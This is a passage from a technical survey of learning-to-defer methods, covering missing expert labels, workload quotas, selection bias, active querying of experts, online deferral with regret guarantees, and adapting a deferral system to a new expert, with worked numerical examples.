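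Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the loss when coverage missed its target, but the penalty's weight was hard to tune. On CIFAR-100, with a target coverage of 0.2, a weight of 1 gave a coverage of 0 and a weight of 50 gave a coverage of 1. Their constraint doesn't need a penalty weight, but it applies to one small batch of training cases at a time, and small batches represent the whole data set poorly.

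### Results by missing rate

Nguyen and colleagues started with fully labelled data and deleted a fixed share of each expert's labels at random. They compared their method with two alternatives. The first, a naive method, never chooses an expert on a training case that she hasn't labelled. The second is hard imputation, as used by Hemmer and colleagues, which here uses the semi-supervised algorithms MixMatch and FixMatch to guess the missing labels.

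The measure is the area under the coverage-accuracy curve, multiplied by 100. This area is the system's accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage from 0 to 1. When no expert predictions are missing, all the methods reduce to the same algorithm, so they have the same result.

| Data | Labels missing | Naive | MixMatch | FixMatch | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 experts | 0% | 75.38 | 75.38 | 75.38 | 75.38 |
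| | 30% | 72.80 | 66.95 | 67.39 | 73.33 |
| | 50% | 70.83 | 66.80 | 67.27 | 72.13 |
| | 70% | 67.68 | 65.52 | 66.52 | 71.19 |
| Chaoyang, 2 experts | 0% | 89.49 | 89.49 | 89.49 | 89.49 |
| | 30% | 87.48 | 86.90 | 86.86 | 90.50 |
| | 50% | 87.46 | 88.12 | 86.66 | 90.03 |
| | 70% | 87.09 | 87.11 | 86.92 | 88.41 |
| Chaoyang, 3 experts | 50% | 89.94 | 88.55 | 90.33 | 91.07 |
| MiceBone, 8 experts | 0% | 79.58 | 79.58 | 79.58 | 79.58 |
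| | 30% | 79.67 | 81.02 | 81.87 | 83.48 |
| | 50% | 80.30 | 82.19 | 82.12 | 83.69 |
| | 70% | 81.31 | 80.60 | 82.55 | 83.10 |

On CIFAR-100, the task was again to name an image's group. Each of the two simulated experts was always right on ten of the 20 groups and wrong half the time on the other ten. Expectation-maximisation's lead over the naive method grew from 0.53 points with 30% of labels missing to 3.51 points with 70% missing. At 70%, if the deletions were independent, about half of the images had no label from either expert (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). On those images, the naive method can only choose the classifier, regardless of the experts' strengths.

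Imputation did worse than the naive method at every missing rate. Nguyen and colleagues explain that semi-supervised learning relies on similar images having similar annotations. These experts' errors were random flips, so an expert could label two nearly identical images differently if they came from a group the expert was weak on.

How the baseline guesses the missing labels is probably another reason. Hemmer and colleagues predicted whether the expert was right and filled in the true label if she was, whereas the baseline in this comparison uses a network to guess the expert's answer directly from the image. Even on a group where the expert is perfect, the guess is wrong whenever the network misclassifies the image, so the imputed expert can look hardly better than an ordinary classifier. This would explain why imputation lost about eight points with only 30% of the labels missing. The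 comparison is therefore weaker evidence against imputing expert correctness.

The **Chaoyang** data set contains images of colon tissue in four categories, labelled by three pathologists. Their accuracy is 91%, 87% and 99%, but the true label is the majority vote of the same three people, so each pathologist's accuracy is measured partly against their own labels. The version with two experts leaves out the most accurate one. Expectation-maximisation beat the best alternative at every missing rate, by 1.3 to 3.0 points with two experts and by 0.7 points with three.

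On MiceBone, the naive method's results improved as more labels went missing. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete data, the naive method favoured an annotator who was right on 86.59% of the training images but only 84.45% of the test images. With 70% of labels missing, it favoured another annotator, who was right on 85.29% of the test images. When most cases went to people, all the methods did worse than the best human alone.

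Expectation-maximisation with 30% of labels missing also scored higher on Chaoyang and MiceBone than the shared algorithm with complete labels. This may be because the experts' own models make training more stable, but the results are reported without a measure of spread, so chance may also contribute. The CIFAR-100 results are easier to interpret because accuracy falls steadily as more labels are missing.

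Another test used a single radiologist from the chest X-ray data, with 20% of her readings missing. Expectation-maximisation scored 93.40 and the best alternative scored 92.26. Nguyen and colleagues report that she was 99% accurate, so there is little to learn about where she errs. They chose her the same way Hemmer and colleagues chose theirs.

### What an even workload costs

To measure the cost of sharing the work evenly, Nguyen and colleagues trained systems on Chaoyang with half of each expert's labels missing. With two experts and a target coverage of 0.5, accuracy was 90.13% without limits on each person's share and 89.69% with equal shares. With three experts and a target coverage of 0.25, the difference was larger:

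| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Classifier | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 91% | 87% | 99% | 82% | |
| Share of cases, no limits | 16.5% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.42% |
| Share of cases, equal limits | 26.5% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.35% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the accuracy lost by giving experts equal shares of the work as less than one percentage point. With three experts, however, the loss is 1.07 points. The error rate rises from 2.58% to 3.65%, an increase of about 40%, which in a hospital could matter more than dividing the work equally. On MiceBone, equal shares improved accuracy because they stopped the system from relying on whichever expert happened to do best on the training images.

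The comparison assumes that an expert stays just as accurate when she gets more work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when the average was 50. The third pathologist handles 46.3% of the cases, so the unequal system would lose its advantage if the extra cases lowered her accuracy by 2.3 points.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build this effect into the deferral decision. Their simulated expert improves briefly as she warms up, then tires with each case she receives. In one setting, her accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then declines towards 70%. The system learns to decide whether to defer based on the current case and how many cases she has already handled, while keeping her total number of cases within lower and upper limits. It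 was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage. However, the fatigue curves came from psychological theory, not from measurements of the experts in the data.

Expectation-maximisation also needs more memory and training time as the team grows, since every expert needs her own network during training. For MiceBone's eight experts, training took 12.8 GPU-hours, compared with 4.4 for the naive method and 29.7 for imputing each expert separately with FixMatch. For large teams, Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping similar experts so that each group shares a model, or training one model that takes a description of the expert as an input.

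### One prediction per case and a daily quota

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, by Alves, Leitão and colleagues, introduces *DeCCaF*, which uses one model for all the experts. The model takes a case and an expert's identity and estimates the probability that the expert is right. Each training case needs a true label, one expert's prediction and that expert's identity. What the model learns from one expert's mistakes can improve its estimates for the others, which helps when each expert has labelled few cases. A separate classifier learns from the true labels.

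The method then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, for example a day's work. It looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of being right, subject to each person's quota. Suppose two analysts can each take one case, and their probabilities of being right are as follows:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Case 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A system that assigns the cases one by one gives case 1 to A, who is slightly better at it. This leaves case 2 for B, and the expected number of correct answers is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Assigning both together gives case 1 to B and case 2 to A, for a total of 1.80. Leitão and colleagues asked for this arrangement, which puts the better analyst on the case where her colleague is likely to fail.

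Quotas are applied only at this stage, so a manager can change them every day without retraining, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' method includes the shares in training. This flexibility requires cases to wait until there is a batch to assign. Finding the best assignment can also take a very long time, so Alves and colleagues set a time limit and used the best assignment a general-purpose solver had found by then. They saw no significant improvement beyond 60 seconds.

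DeCCaF was tested on bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, each with about 2,900 past predictions. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these among the analysts and a classifier. In one setting, a missed fraud added 1 to the loss and a false alarm added 0.057. The average loss per 100 cases was 3.40 for DeCCaF, 3.63 for a one-vs-all system with a separate model for each analyst, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone.

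DeCCaF did significantly better than the one-vs-all system in five of six settings. In the sixth, where false alarms carried the smallest penalty and the first model flagged fewer applications, it did no better than random assignment. In that setting, the team model was worse than chance at ranking the analysts' right and wrong answers, so DeCCaF had no useful estimates to optimise.

Alves and colleagues credit the gains to modelling the team jointly, but the one-vs-all system also differed in how it assigned cases. It assigned them one by one, passing each to the next-best analyst when the best had no capacity left. The two systems were about equally good at ranking the analysts' right and wrong answers, which suggests that much of the gain came from assigning the batch as a whole.

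### When the missing labels are not missing at random

Nguyen and colleagues deleted labels at random, and Alves and colleagues gave each past case to a randomly chosen analyst, so in both experiments the cases an expert had labelled were a fair sample of all the cases she might receive. Real records differ because people chose which cases each expert saw. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts review the purchases on which the model is least confident. In the hospital described in *Subspecialized radiology reporting*, radiologists at first picked examinations from a common list as they wished, and later read mainly within their own specialties.

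Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled. Each is right on 95% of clear images and 70% of difficult ones. The hospital sends most of its difficult images to A:

| | Clear images | Difficult images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either radiologist, on all the hospital's images | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| A, on the images she has read | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| B, on the images she has read | 95% | 5% | 94% |

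A system that estimates one accuracy for each radiologist would rate B 19 points above A and send the deferred cases to B, although the two are equally good.

If the difficulty is visible in the image or in the hospital's records, the system can correct the mistake by estimating accuracy separately for clear and difficult images. To estimate A's overall accuracy, it can also give more weight to the kinds of image she has rarely read. Clear images make up 80% of the total but only 20% of her readings, so each one gets a weight of 4, and each difficult image gets a weight of 1/4. The weighted result is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, the correct value.

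This correction is called inverse propensity weighting. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a related problem, where records contain the outcome of the action a person took but not of the alternatives. The weighting makes estimates less precise. If A has read 100 images, her estimated accuracy depends heavily on the 20 clear ones, and its standard error is about 4.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for 100 random images. About 55 random images would have given the same precision.

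Weighting only works if the expert had some chance of seeing every kind of case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls a condition like this the positivity assumption. A deferral system that always keeps easy cases violates it. Suppose analysts are right on 75% of the difficult purchases they review and would be right on 99% of the easy ones, which they never see. A model trained on their records may predict 75% for the easy purchases too. If the classifier is right on 97% of the easy ones, the system keeps them all and never collects the expert predictions that would correct its estimate. Leitão and colleagues conclude that imputation fails on such data, and that a deferral system can't simply retrain on the cases it has deferred.

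Selection bias is harder to correct when experts choose cases using information the model doesn't have. Suppose the model's inputs don't distinguish between the images in a group, but half of the patients have notes that make the diagnosis straightforward. A radiologist is right on 95% of the straightforward cases and 65% of the rest, or 80% overall. When she picks her own cases, 90% of them are straightforward, so her recorded accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 92%. If a classifier is right on 85% of the group, the system would defer the whole group to her, and accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%. More records of the same kind would reduce the variance of the estimate of her accuracy but not its bias.

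Expectation-maximisation doesn't correct for how experts choose their cases. Its likelihood includes the labels and the experts' answers but not why some answers are missing. If an expert chose her cases using information that the model lacks, the E-step fills in her missing answers as if she had chosen her cases at random.

Sometimes the true label is also missing, depending on the expert's own answer. Leitão and colleagues note that a company can find out whether a purchase was fraudulent only if nobody declines it. Suppose an analyst declines 20 of 100 purchases, ten of which were legitimate, and accepts 80, of which four were fraudulent. She was right on 86 of the 100. The company only learns the outcomes of the 80 she accepted, where she was right 95% of the time, so it never finds out that ten of the purchases she declined were legitimate.

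Alves and colleagues propose occasionally sending each expert some randomly selected cases. Their second reason is that a deferral system lowers the best analyst's measured accuracy by giving her the hardest cases, and an employer might then judge her unfairly. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* makes a similar suggestion for radiologists. If software reports the normal X-rays on its own, radiologists may see mostly abnormal ones, and their sense of what is normal may shift. Giving them some normal X-rays at random could limit this.

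Random cases accumulate slowly. If a radiologist reads 50 images a day and one in 20 is chosen at random, she needs 40 working days to read 100 random images. If she is right on 90% of them, those 100 images are enough to estimate her overall accuracy to within about six percentage points. But they would include only about ten errors, too few to show which kinds of images she tends to misread.

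## Choosing which cases the expert labels

Most randomly chosen cases reveal little new about an expert. If a radiologist has been right on every clear image so far, she will probably be right on the next one too. A hospital that can ask for only a few readings may learn more by choosing images on which it can't predict whether she will be right. Methods that let the learner choose which cases to label are called active learning.

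### Halving the range

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes how faint an abnormality is, and the images are spread evenly over this range. The radiologist is right on every image below some threshold and wrong on every image above it, but nobody knows the threshold. The hospital has the true labels, so each reading shows on which side of the threshold the image lies. It asks about the middle of the remaining range each time. If the threshold is 0.8, the first seven readings are:

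| Image | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.781 | 0.797 | 0.805 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |

The threshold must lie between 0.797 and 0.805, a range less than 0.01 wide. If the images were chosen at random, she would have to read about 200 to get a range this narrow on average.

The general form of this search is the CAL algorithm, which dates from 1994. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) summarizes its rule as querying only when the label cannot be inferred. CAL keeps every candidate function that fits the answers so far, which here means every threshold still possible. If all the candidates give a case the same label, a query would add nothing. Otherwise, the case belongs to the disagreement region, and the answer eliminates some candidates. CAL picks random cases from this region instead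 of the midpoint, but in the example it would still take only about ten queries on average instead of seven. For larger models, tracking all the remaining candidates generally takes too much computation.

The chosen readings are not a fair sample of the radiologist's work. She was right on four of the seven chosen images, but she is right on 80% of all images.

Halving also works badly when errors are rare. Suppose she errs only inside one short interval that covers 5% of the images and could be anywhere. Each right answer then rules out few of the interval's possible positions, so the hospital may need about 20 queries to find the first error. It can use halving to locate the two ends of the interval only after that. More generally, the survey *Active Learning* (2020) reports that when a problem has a perfect solution, binary search in one dimension can reach an error of ε with about log(1/ε)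 labels. In two or more dimensions, the worst case can require about 1/ε labels.

The disagreement coefficient measures this difficulty. Some candidates differ from the true function on at most a share t of the cases. The coefficient is the share of cases on which at least one of these candidates differs from the true function, divided by t, for the t that makes this ratio largest. It is 2 for the threshold, because thresholds within t on either side cover a range of 2t. It is at least 10 for the short interval, because two separate intervals of this length differ on only 10% of images, but together all such intervals cover the whole range. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) proves a logarithmic label count when a perfect solution exists, but only if this coefficient is bounded.

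### Querying where rejectors disagree

Charusaie and colleagues adapted CAL to deferral. Their candidates are pairs of a classifier and a rejector, and they assume that at least one pair makes no errors. They also assume that the true labels are available, so the algorithm can start by discarding every pair whose classifier errs on a case that the rejector doesn't defer to the expert.

Two remaining classifier-rejector pairs can give different answers only where their rejectors disagree. If both rejectors keep a case, both classifiers are right, and if both defer it, the same expert answers. The algorithm therefore asks the expert to label random cases on which at least two of the remaining rejectors disagree. It then discards every pair that defers a case the expert got wrong.

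If exactly one pair is perfect, a large enough batch of queries halves the disagreement region with high probability. About log₂(1/ε) batches then reduce the system loss to ε. The batch size depends on the VC dimensions of the two hypothesis classes and on the square of the disagreement coefficient, but hardly on ε.

If several pairs are perfect, the algorithm can stall. Charusaie and colleagues give an example with two equally common images whose true labels are 0 and 1. One classifier labels both correctly, and the other always answers 0. One rejector defers only the second image, and the other defers nothing. The expert is right on the second image. (Their description first has her always answering 0, but the example only works if she is right here, as the later steps assume.)

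Three of the four possible pairs are perfect. The exception combines the classifier that always answers 0 with the rejector that never defers. Since the rejectors disagree about the second image, the algorithm asks the expert about it. Her answer is right and eliminates no pair, so the rejectors still disagree and the algorithm keeps asking about the same image forever.

Here the stall only wastes queries, because all the remaining pairs are perfect. In a larger problem, it can make the expert's mistakes hard to find, and under this rule only her mistakes eliminate pairs. If she and the classifier are both right on half of all images, the rejectors can go on disagreeing about that half. The algorithm keeps drawing images from it, and the images she gets wrong make up a shrinking share of the disagreement region. The search then does little better than random sampling. In practice, there is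 unlikely to be only one perfect pair, since a competent expert and a good classifier are usually both right on the easy cases.

### Disagreement on Disagreements

Charusaie and colleagues' second algorithm avoids the stall by first learning only where the expert errs. They call it Disagreement on Disagreements, because it looks for cases on which candidate functions disagree about whether the expert disagrees with the true label. It has three steps:

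1. Run CAL on a class D of functions that predict, from the input alone, whether the expert is right. Each round asks her about a batch of cases on which the remaining functions disagree.
2. Collect a large set of cases with true labels only, and use one of the remaining functions to fill in whether she would have been right on each.
3. Choose a classifier and a rejector that together make no errors on the completed data.

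In the two-image example, a single reading shows whether the expert is right on the second image, and the algorithm doesn't query that image again. Several pairs are perfect, but this doesn't matter because the algorithm searches for the expert's errors, which have only one correct description.

The guarantee needs two assumptions. Some classifier and rejector must together reach zero system loss, and some function in D must predict the expert's errors exactly. Up to a constant factor, the number of expert predictions needed for a system loss of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, is then

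> d(D) · Θ · log(Θ · log(1/ε) / δ) · log(1/ε)

where d(D) is the VC dimension of D and Θ is its disagreement coefficient. The classifier's and rejector's classes don't appear, because the queries ignore them. This can also be a drawback. The algorithm may spend queries on finding the exact edge of the expert's errors in a region where the classifier is always right and deferral is unnecessary.

The proof first shows that the chosen function is wrong about the expert on at most a fraction ε/4 of cases. Using it to fill in whether she is correct therefore adds little to the system loss. Hard imputed labels can lead to the wrong deferral rule when an expert's answers are partly random, but not here, because the second assumption excludes randomness.

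The second and third steps still use many true labels, on the order of 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors. The constants in the proof apply to values of ε below about one in 14 million, so the theorem describes how the numbers grow as ε shrinks, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many readings to buy.

### How much of the saving comes from the assumptions

Charusaie and colleagues compare their log(1/ε) with the roughly 1/ε² expert predictions in their bound for randomly chosen annotations. However, only the log(1/ε) result assumes that zero loss is achievable. Under that assumption, random sampling needs only on the order of 1/ε labels, and Charusaie and colleagues use this rate themselves to estimate how many true labels the first algorithm needs at the start. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) likewise uses d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, as the benchmark for random sampling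 in this case.

Without constants and minor factors, the growth rates give:

| Method | Growth | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases, no perfect solution assumed | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Random cases, perfect solution exists | 1/ε | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chosen cases, perfect solution exists | log₂(1/ε) | 3 | 7 | 10 |

At ε = 0.01, the assumptions alone reduce the count from 10,000 to 100. Choosing the cases reduces it further to 7, but this reduction also depends on the assumptions.

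Suppose the radiologist follows the threshold but slips on a random 5% of images, giving a right answer where she is usually wrong or the reverse. The chance of at least one slip in seven readings is 30%. A slip makes the search permanently discard the half of the range that contains the threshold, so later answers can't correct it. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) studies a more cautious algorithm that allows for such noise. The bound on the number of labels it needs contains the factor (ν/ε)², where ν is the lowest error that any candidate can reach. With ν fixed at 0.05, this factor is 25 at ε = 0.01 and 2,500 at ε = 0.001, so it again grows as 1/ε².

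The advantage can survive noise. In the example, the hospital could ask about three similar images at each step and take the majority answer. This takes 21 readings instead of seven and reduces the risk of a wrong turn from 30% to 5%. It works because her accuracy drops sharply from 95% to 5% at the threshold. The *Active Learning* survey notes that the exponential saving can return under conditions like this, which keep cases away from the point of indecision. If her accuracy instead declined gradually and crossed the classifier's, each step near the crossing would need more readings than the last, although mistakes there would also do less harm.

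Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. The usual simulated expert on CIFAR-10 is perfect on five classes and guesses on the others. Even she violates the second assumption, because no function of the image can predict which of her guesses will be correct.

The paper tests Disagreement on Disagreements only on synthetic data that fit the assumptions. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Above 0.3, the label is always 1 and the expert is always wrong. Below 0.3, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the expert is always right. The best system defers below 0.3, predicts 1 above it and makes no errors. The classifiers and rejectors each came from a random set of 100 thresholds, so about seven well-chosen questions could identify the right threshold.

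On average over 1,000 random training sets, Disagreement on Disagreements needed fewer expert predictions than joint or staged learning to reach a similar error. This confirms that the method works where halving works. Charusaie and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for other comparisons in the same paper but did not test this algorithm on it. They left practical versions of the algorithm for future work.

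### Choosing an expert as well as a case

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) extends active querying to several experts and allows for noise. In its main version, the classifier is already trained and counts as one of the experts, and the true labels are known. For each training case, the algorithm picks one expert at random and asks her with a probability equal to the largest difference, among the remaining deferral rules, in the part of the surrogate loss that concerns her. It therefore rarely asks when the remaining rules all score her about equally on that case.

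When the algorithm queries the expert, it uses inverse propensity weighting to correct for how it selects cases, so the chosen cases still give an unbiased estimate of the loss on all cases. It discards a rule only when the rule's estimated loss is clearly above the lowest, so one unlucky answer can't eliminate the best rule.

For T training cases, the bound on the number of queries has a part that grows roughly as √T and a part proportional to E\*·T, where E\* is the lowest surrogate loss any rule can reach. If E\* is zero, only the first part remains, and a sharper analysis makes it logarithmic. But E\* can be well above zero even when a rule with zero system loss exists. If two experts are both right on a case, the loss rewards a high softmax share for each, but the two shares can't both be 1. With natural logarithms, such a case adds at least 2 log 2, or 1.39 before rescaling. The logarithmic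 bound therefore requires that two experts are hardly ever right on the same case, which is similar to the uniqueness condition in Charusaie and colleagues' first algorithm.

DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on ten public data sets, with one simulated expert per class who was always right on that class and guessed on the others. The method matched the accuracy of a standard method that asks every expert about every case. It made about 35–40% as many queries on data with two classes, and less than 30% as many on data with more classes.

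Most of this saving comes from asking at most one expert per case. That limit halves the queries with two experts and cuts them to less than 4% with the 26 experts of one data set. On the two-class data, the algorithm still asked about roughly 70–80% of the cases, so choosing when to ask saved only 20–30% of the queries that remained under this limit. A comparison with asking one random expert about every case would have shown how much the choice matters for accuracy.

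### When only deferral brings an answer

A system can also learn while it is in use, without a separate round of annotation. Each deferred case then adds an expert prediction, but when the system decides a case itself, it doesn't learn what the expert would have answered. Each decision therefore affects both the current case and what the system can learn for later ones.

Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of a certain kind of image and the radiologist on 80%. The system defers the first five such images to her. There is a 26% chance that she gets three or fewer right, which would put her estimated accuracy at 60% or lower. A system that relies on this estimate stops deferring these images, collects no more of her answers, and stays ten percentage points less accurate on them than it could be. If the system instead overestimates her accuracy, it keeps deferring and soon records enough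 of her errors to correct the estimate.

To avoid getting stuck on a wrong estimate, the system must sometimes defer when its current estimate favours the classifier. This exploration adds loss whenever the estimate was correct. Regret measures the loss added by learning. It is the system's total loss over T cases minus that of a reference policy, such as the best fixed rule in hindsight, on the same cases.

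If regret grows more slowly than T, the average extra loss per case goes to zero. Over 10,000 cases, a regret of √T would mean one extra error per 100 cases, and a regret of T^(2/3) would mean 4.6. Over a million cases, these rates would fall to 0.1 and 1 per 100. Three papers from 2026 prove such guarantees for different kinds of feedback.

### Experts who come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of cases in which the available experts change from one case to the next, as they would with hospital shifts, and the experts' accuracy may drift. For each case, the system predicts a label itself or defers to an available expert. It then learns only whether that choice was right, so if its own label was wrong, it isn't told the correct one.

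The algorithm gives each label and each expert a score that is a linear function of the input, and normally picks the highest-scoring available option. With a small probability γ, it instead picks one of the available options at random. After each case, it updates the scores with a gradient step on a surrogate loss, ignoring absent experts. This step uses inverse propensity weighting, which gives an option the algorithm had a 2% chance of picking a weight of 50, so the estimate is very noisy.

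Dang and colleagues prove that the system's expected regret against the best fixed linear scoring rule grows no faster than T^(2/3). The proof assumes that a single linear rule achieves, on every case, the lowest surrogate loss that any rule in the class could achieve on that case alone. The guarantee holds even if experts change over time, but a fixed rule can follow the changes only if the input contains information about them, such as the time.

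The bound improves to √T under an extra condition. Each label gets a weight equal to its probability, and each available expert gets a weight equal to 1 minus her expected cost. The condition requires one option to hold at least 1 − 1/√T of the total weight on every case, which is 99% for 10,000 cases. An expert can never hold more than half, because the labels' weights add up to 1 and no expert's weight exceeds 1. The dominant option must therefore be an almost certain label, and the experts must be almost always wrong or too expensive. The improved bound thus applies only when there is practically no reason to defer. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical low-noise regime and don't claim that their test data satisfy it.

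The main experiment used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. At first, each expert was always right on two categories and guessed on the others. In the hardest setting, the experts' availability changed and their strengths moved to other categories. Over five runs, the experts were usually right on the articles the system sent them, and overall accuracy rose while the experts' skills were shifting. The system used a different gradient step from the one in the proof.

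The exploration rate was one half for the first 400 articles and then fell as 10/√t, where t is the number of articles so far. The system therefore picked an option at random for about 6,100 articles, and the options included the four labels as well as deferral. A wrong category does little harm in a news archive, but a hospital could not report random diagnoses to learn from them. It could limit exploration to deferral, so that a doctor would at least see every exploratory case.

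### Correcting an answer after buying it

An inaccurate expert can still be worth asking if her errors are predictable. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study numerical forecasts, where the system has its own free forecast and can buy an expert's. Before buying, it chooses a correction to apply to whatever forecast it receives. The system always sees the true outcome, but it sees an expert's forecast only if it buys it.

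Suppose the free temperature forecast has an average squared error of 3. The expert's forecast is 2 degrees too high on average, random error adds 0.5 to its squared error, and the fee adds 0.2 to the total loss. Without correction, her forecast has a loss of 4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 4.7, so the system should not buy it. Subtracting 2 degrees reduces the loss to 0.7. But to learn this correction, the system has to buy her forecasts while they still appear worse than the free one.

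The Response-Aware UCB algorithm fits each correction as a polynomial in the difference between the expert's forecast and the free one. It mixes a correction learned from that expert alone with one learned from all experts, giving more weight to whichever has worked better for that expert. To decide whether to buy a forecast, it estimates how much the corrected forecast would save, subtracts the fee and adds a bonus that is larger when the estimate is uncertain. The bonus also accounts for past losses having come from corrections that were still being learned. If this total isn't positive for any expert, the system uses its free forecast.

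Regret is measured against a policy that is given all the relevant probabilities and uses the best polynomial correction of the same kind, but must also decide whether to buy before seeing the answer. With high probability, regret grows at most as √T · log(T + 1). This guarantee requires bounded errors, a fixed linear model that gives each expert's best correction from the context, and further linear models for the expected losses with and without buying.

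Montreuil and colleagues compared the algorithm with seven methods that use bought answers unchanged. The average costs, including fees, were:

| Method | Synthetic | Melbourne | Jena | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-Aware UCB | 0.0809 | 4.491 | 3.728 | 2.592 |
| Best method without correction | 0.0832 | 4.614 | 4.022 | 2.637 |

The last three columns use real weather records, with simulated sensors as experts in Melbourne and trained models in Jena and Delhi. The saving was 7% for Jena and less than 3% elsewhere. In Jena and Delhi, the algorithm requested a forecast on every test case, so the gain there can't come from choosing when to request one. When the researchers added the same corrections to simpler rules for requesting forecasts, one of those rules did equally well on three of the four data sets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the correction.

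Deciding when to ask matters more when advice is expensive. As the Jena fee rose to 50 times its original level, the share of cases with a purchase fell from 96% to 0.1%. The algorithm had the lowest cost at all six fees tested, but its lead at the highest fee was small, with a cost of 4.174 against 4.182 for three of the other methods. Those three probably tied because they had stopped buying advice.

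### Language models and a queue of experts

In the third setting, the system has to learn how accurate its own model is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that answers questions and experts who are always right but can review only a few questions. For each question, the system sees a confidence level, such as how many of 20 generated answers agree. It can accept the model's answer and never learn whether it was correct, or put the question in the experts' queue and learn the correct answer only when an expert reaches it.

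In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Without any waiting, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below 75%. A queue lowers this threshold because each deferred question also delays later ones. For instance, if the extra delay adds an average penalty of 0.15, the threshold falls to 60%. A fixed workload share can't adapt this way because it doesn't depend on how many questions are waiting.

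A system that used only the average accuracy so far could permanently overestimate the model's accuracy after one lucky answer. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level, and the first reviewed answer is right. The system then estimates the accuracy at 100% and accepts every later answer at this level without review, so it never corrects the estimate.

The proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, instead uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. With n reviewed answers, of which a share ĥ were right, this is the lowest value v that satisfies

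> n · kl(ĥ, v) ≤ log T + log log T

Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables with probabilities ĥ and v, and T is the total number of rounds. The algorithm then follows the policy that would be optimal if these low estimates were correct. For T = 100,000, three right answers out of three give an estimate of only 1%, so the system keeps deferring. The estimate needs 39 right answers out of 39 to exceed 69.4%, the highest threshold the optimal policy uses in these experiments.

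Saketos and colleagues measure regret against a policy that knows the model's accuracy at each of the K confidence levels and faces the same queue. If every accuracy either differs from the thresholds by at least γ or exactly equals one, in which case either choice is optimal, regret grows at most as K · log(T)/γ. Without such a gap, regret grows at most as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. The guarantees assume that questions arrive independently from a fixed distribution, so a change in the kind of questions could make old estimates misleading.

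The main experiment ran 100 simulations of 100,000 rounds each for two Qwen language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions. On the mathematics problems, agreement among the 20 answers was a useful guide to accuracy. On these problems, a method that used the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right, with no learning, was competitive with KL-PBD.

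On the medical questions, agreement was a weak sign of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The method without learning had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret for both models on all three sets of questions. Its regret was as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's, which suggests that the cautious estimates in the proof lead to more reviews than the system needs.

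## Deferring to an expert the system has barely seen

A deferral system learns the strengths of the expert who labelled its training cases, but a hospital may then use it with somebody else. Suppose half of the X-rays are checks for fractures and half are checks for pneumonia, and two radiologists have opposite strengths:

| | Fractures | Pneumonia | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 80% | 80% | 80% |
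| Radiologist A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Radiologist B | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |

A system trained with A sends her the fracture images, keeps the pneumonia images, and is right on 87.5% of cases. When B takes over, the system still defers the fracture images, and its accuracy falls to 70%, which is worse than B or the classifier alone. Training on both radiologists' readings without recording who made them prevents this drop, but it also loses the gain from deferring to A. The two radiologists are right on an average of 77.5% of each kind of image, so the system never defers and its accuracy stays at 80%.

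Retraining the system for B would bring it back to 87.5%, but that requires a new set of her readings. Several methods are designed to adapt the system using only a few readings. They rely on different assumptions about how a new expert resembles earlier ones.

### Fine-tuning to one person

The simplest approach assumes only that a model of people in general is a good starting point for a model of one person. Raman and Yee (2021), in *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, applied it to Mozannar and Sontag's imputation method, which fills in missing expert predictions using a network that predicts whether the annotator is right. They first trained this network on many people's answers, then on one person's answers for twice as many passes. In a second version, called self-training, they added the network's most confident predictions about that person to the training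 data.

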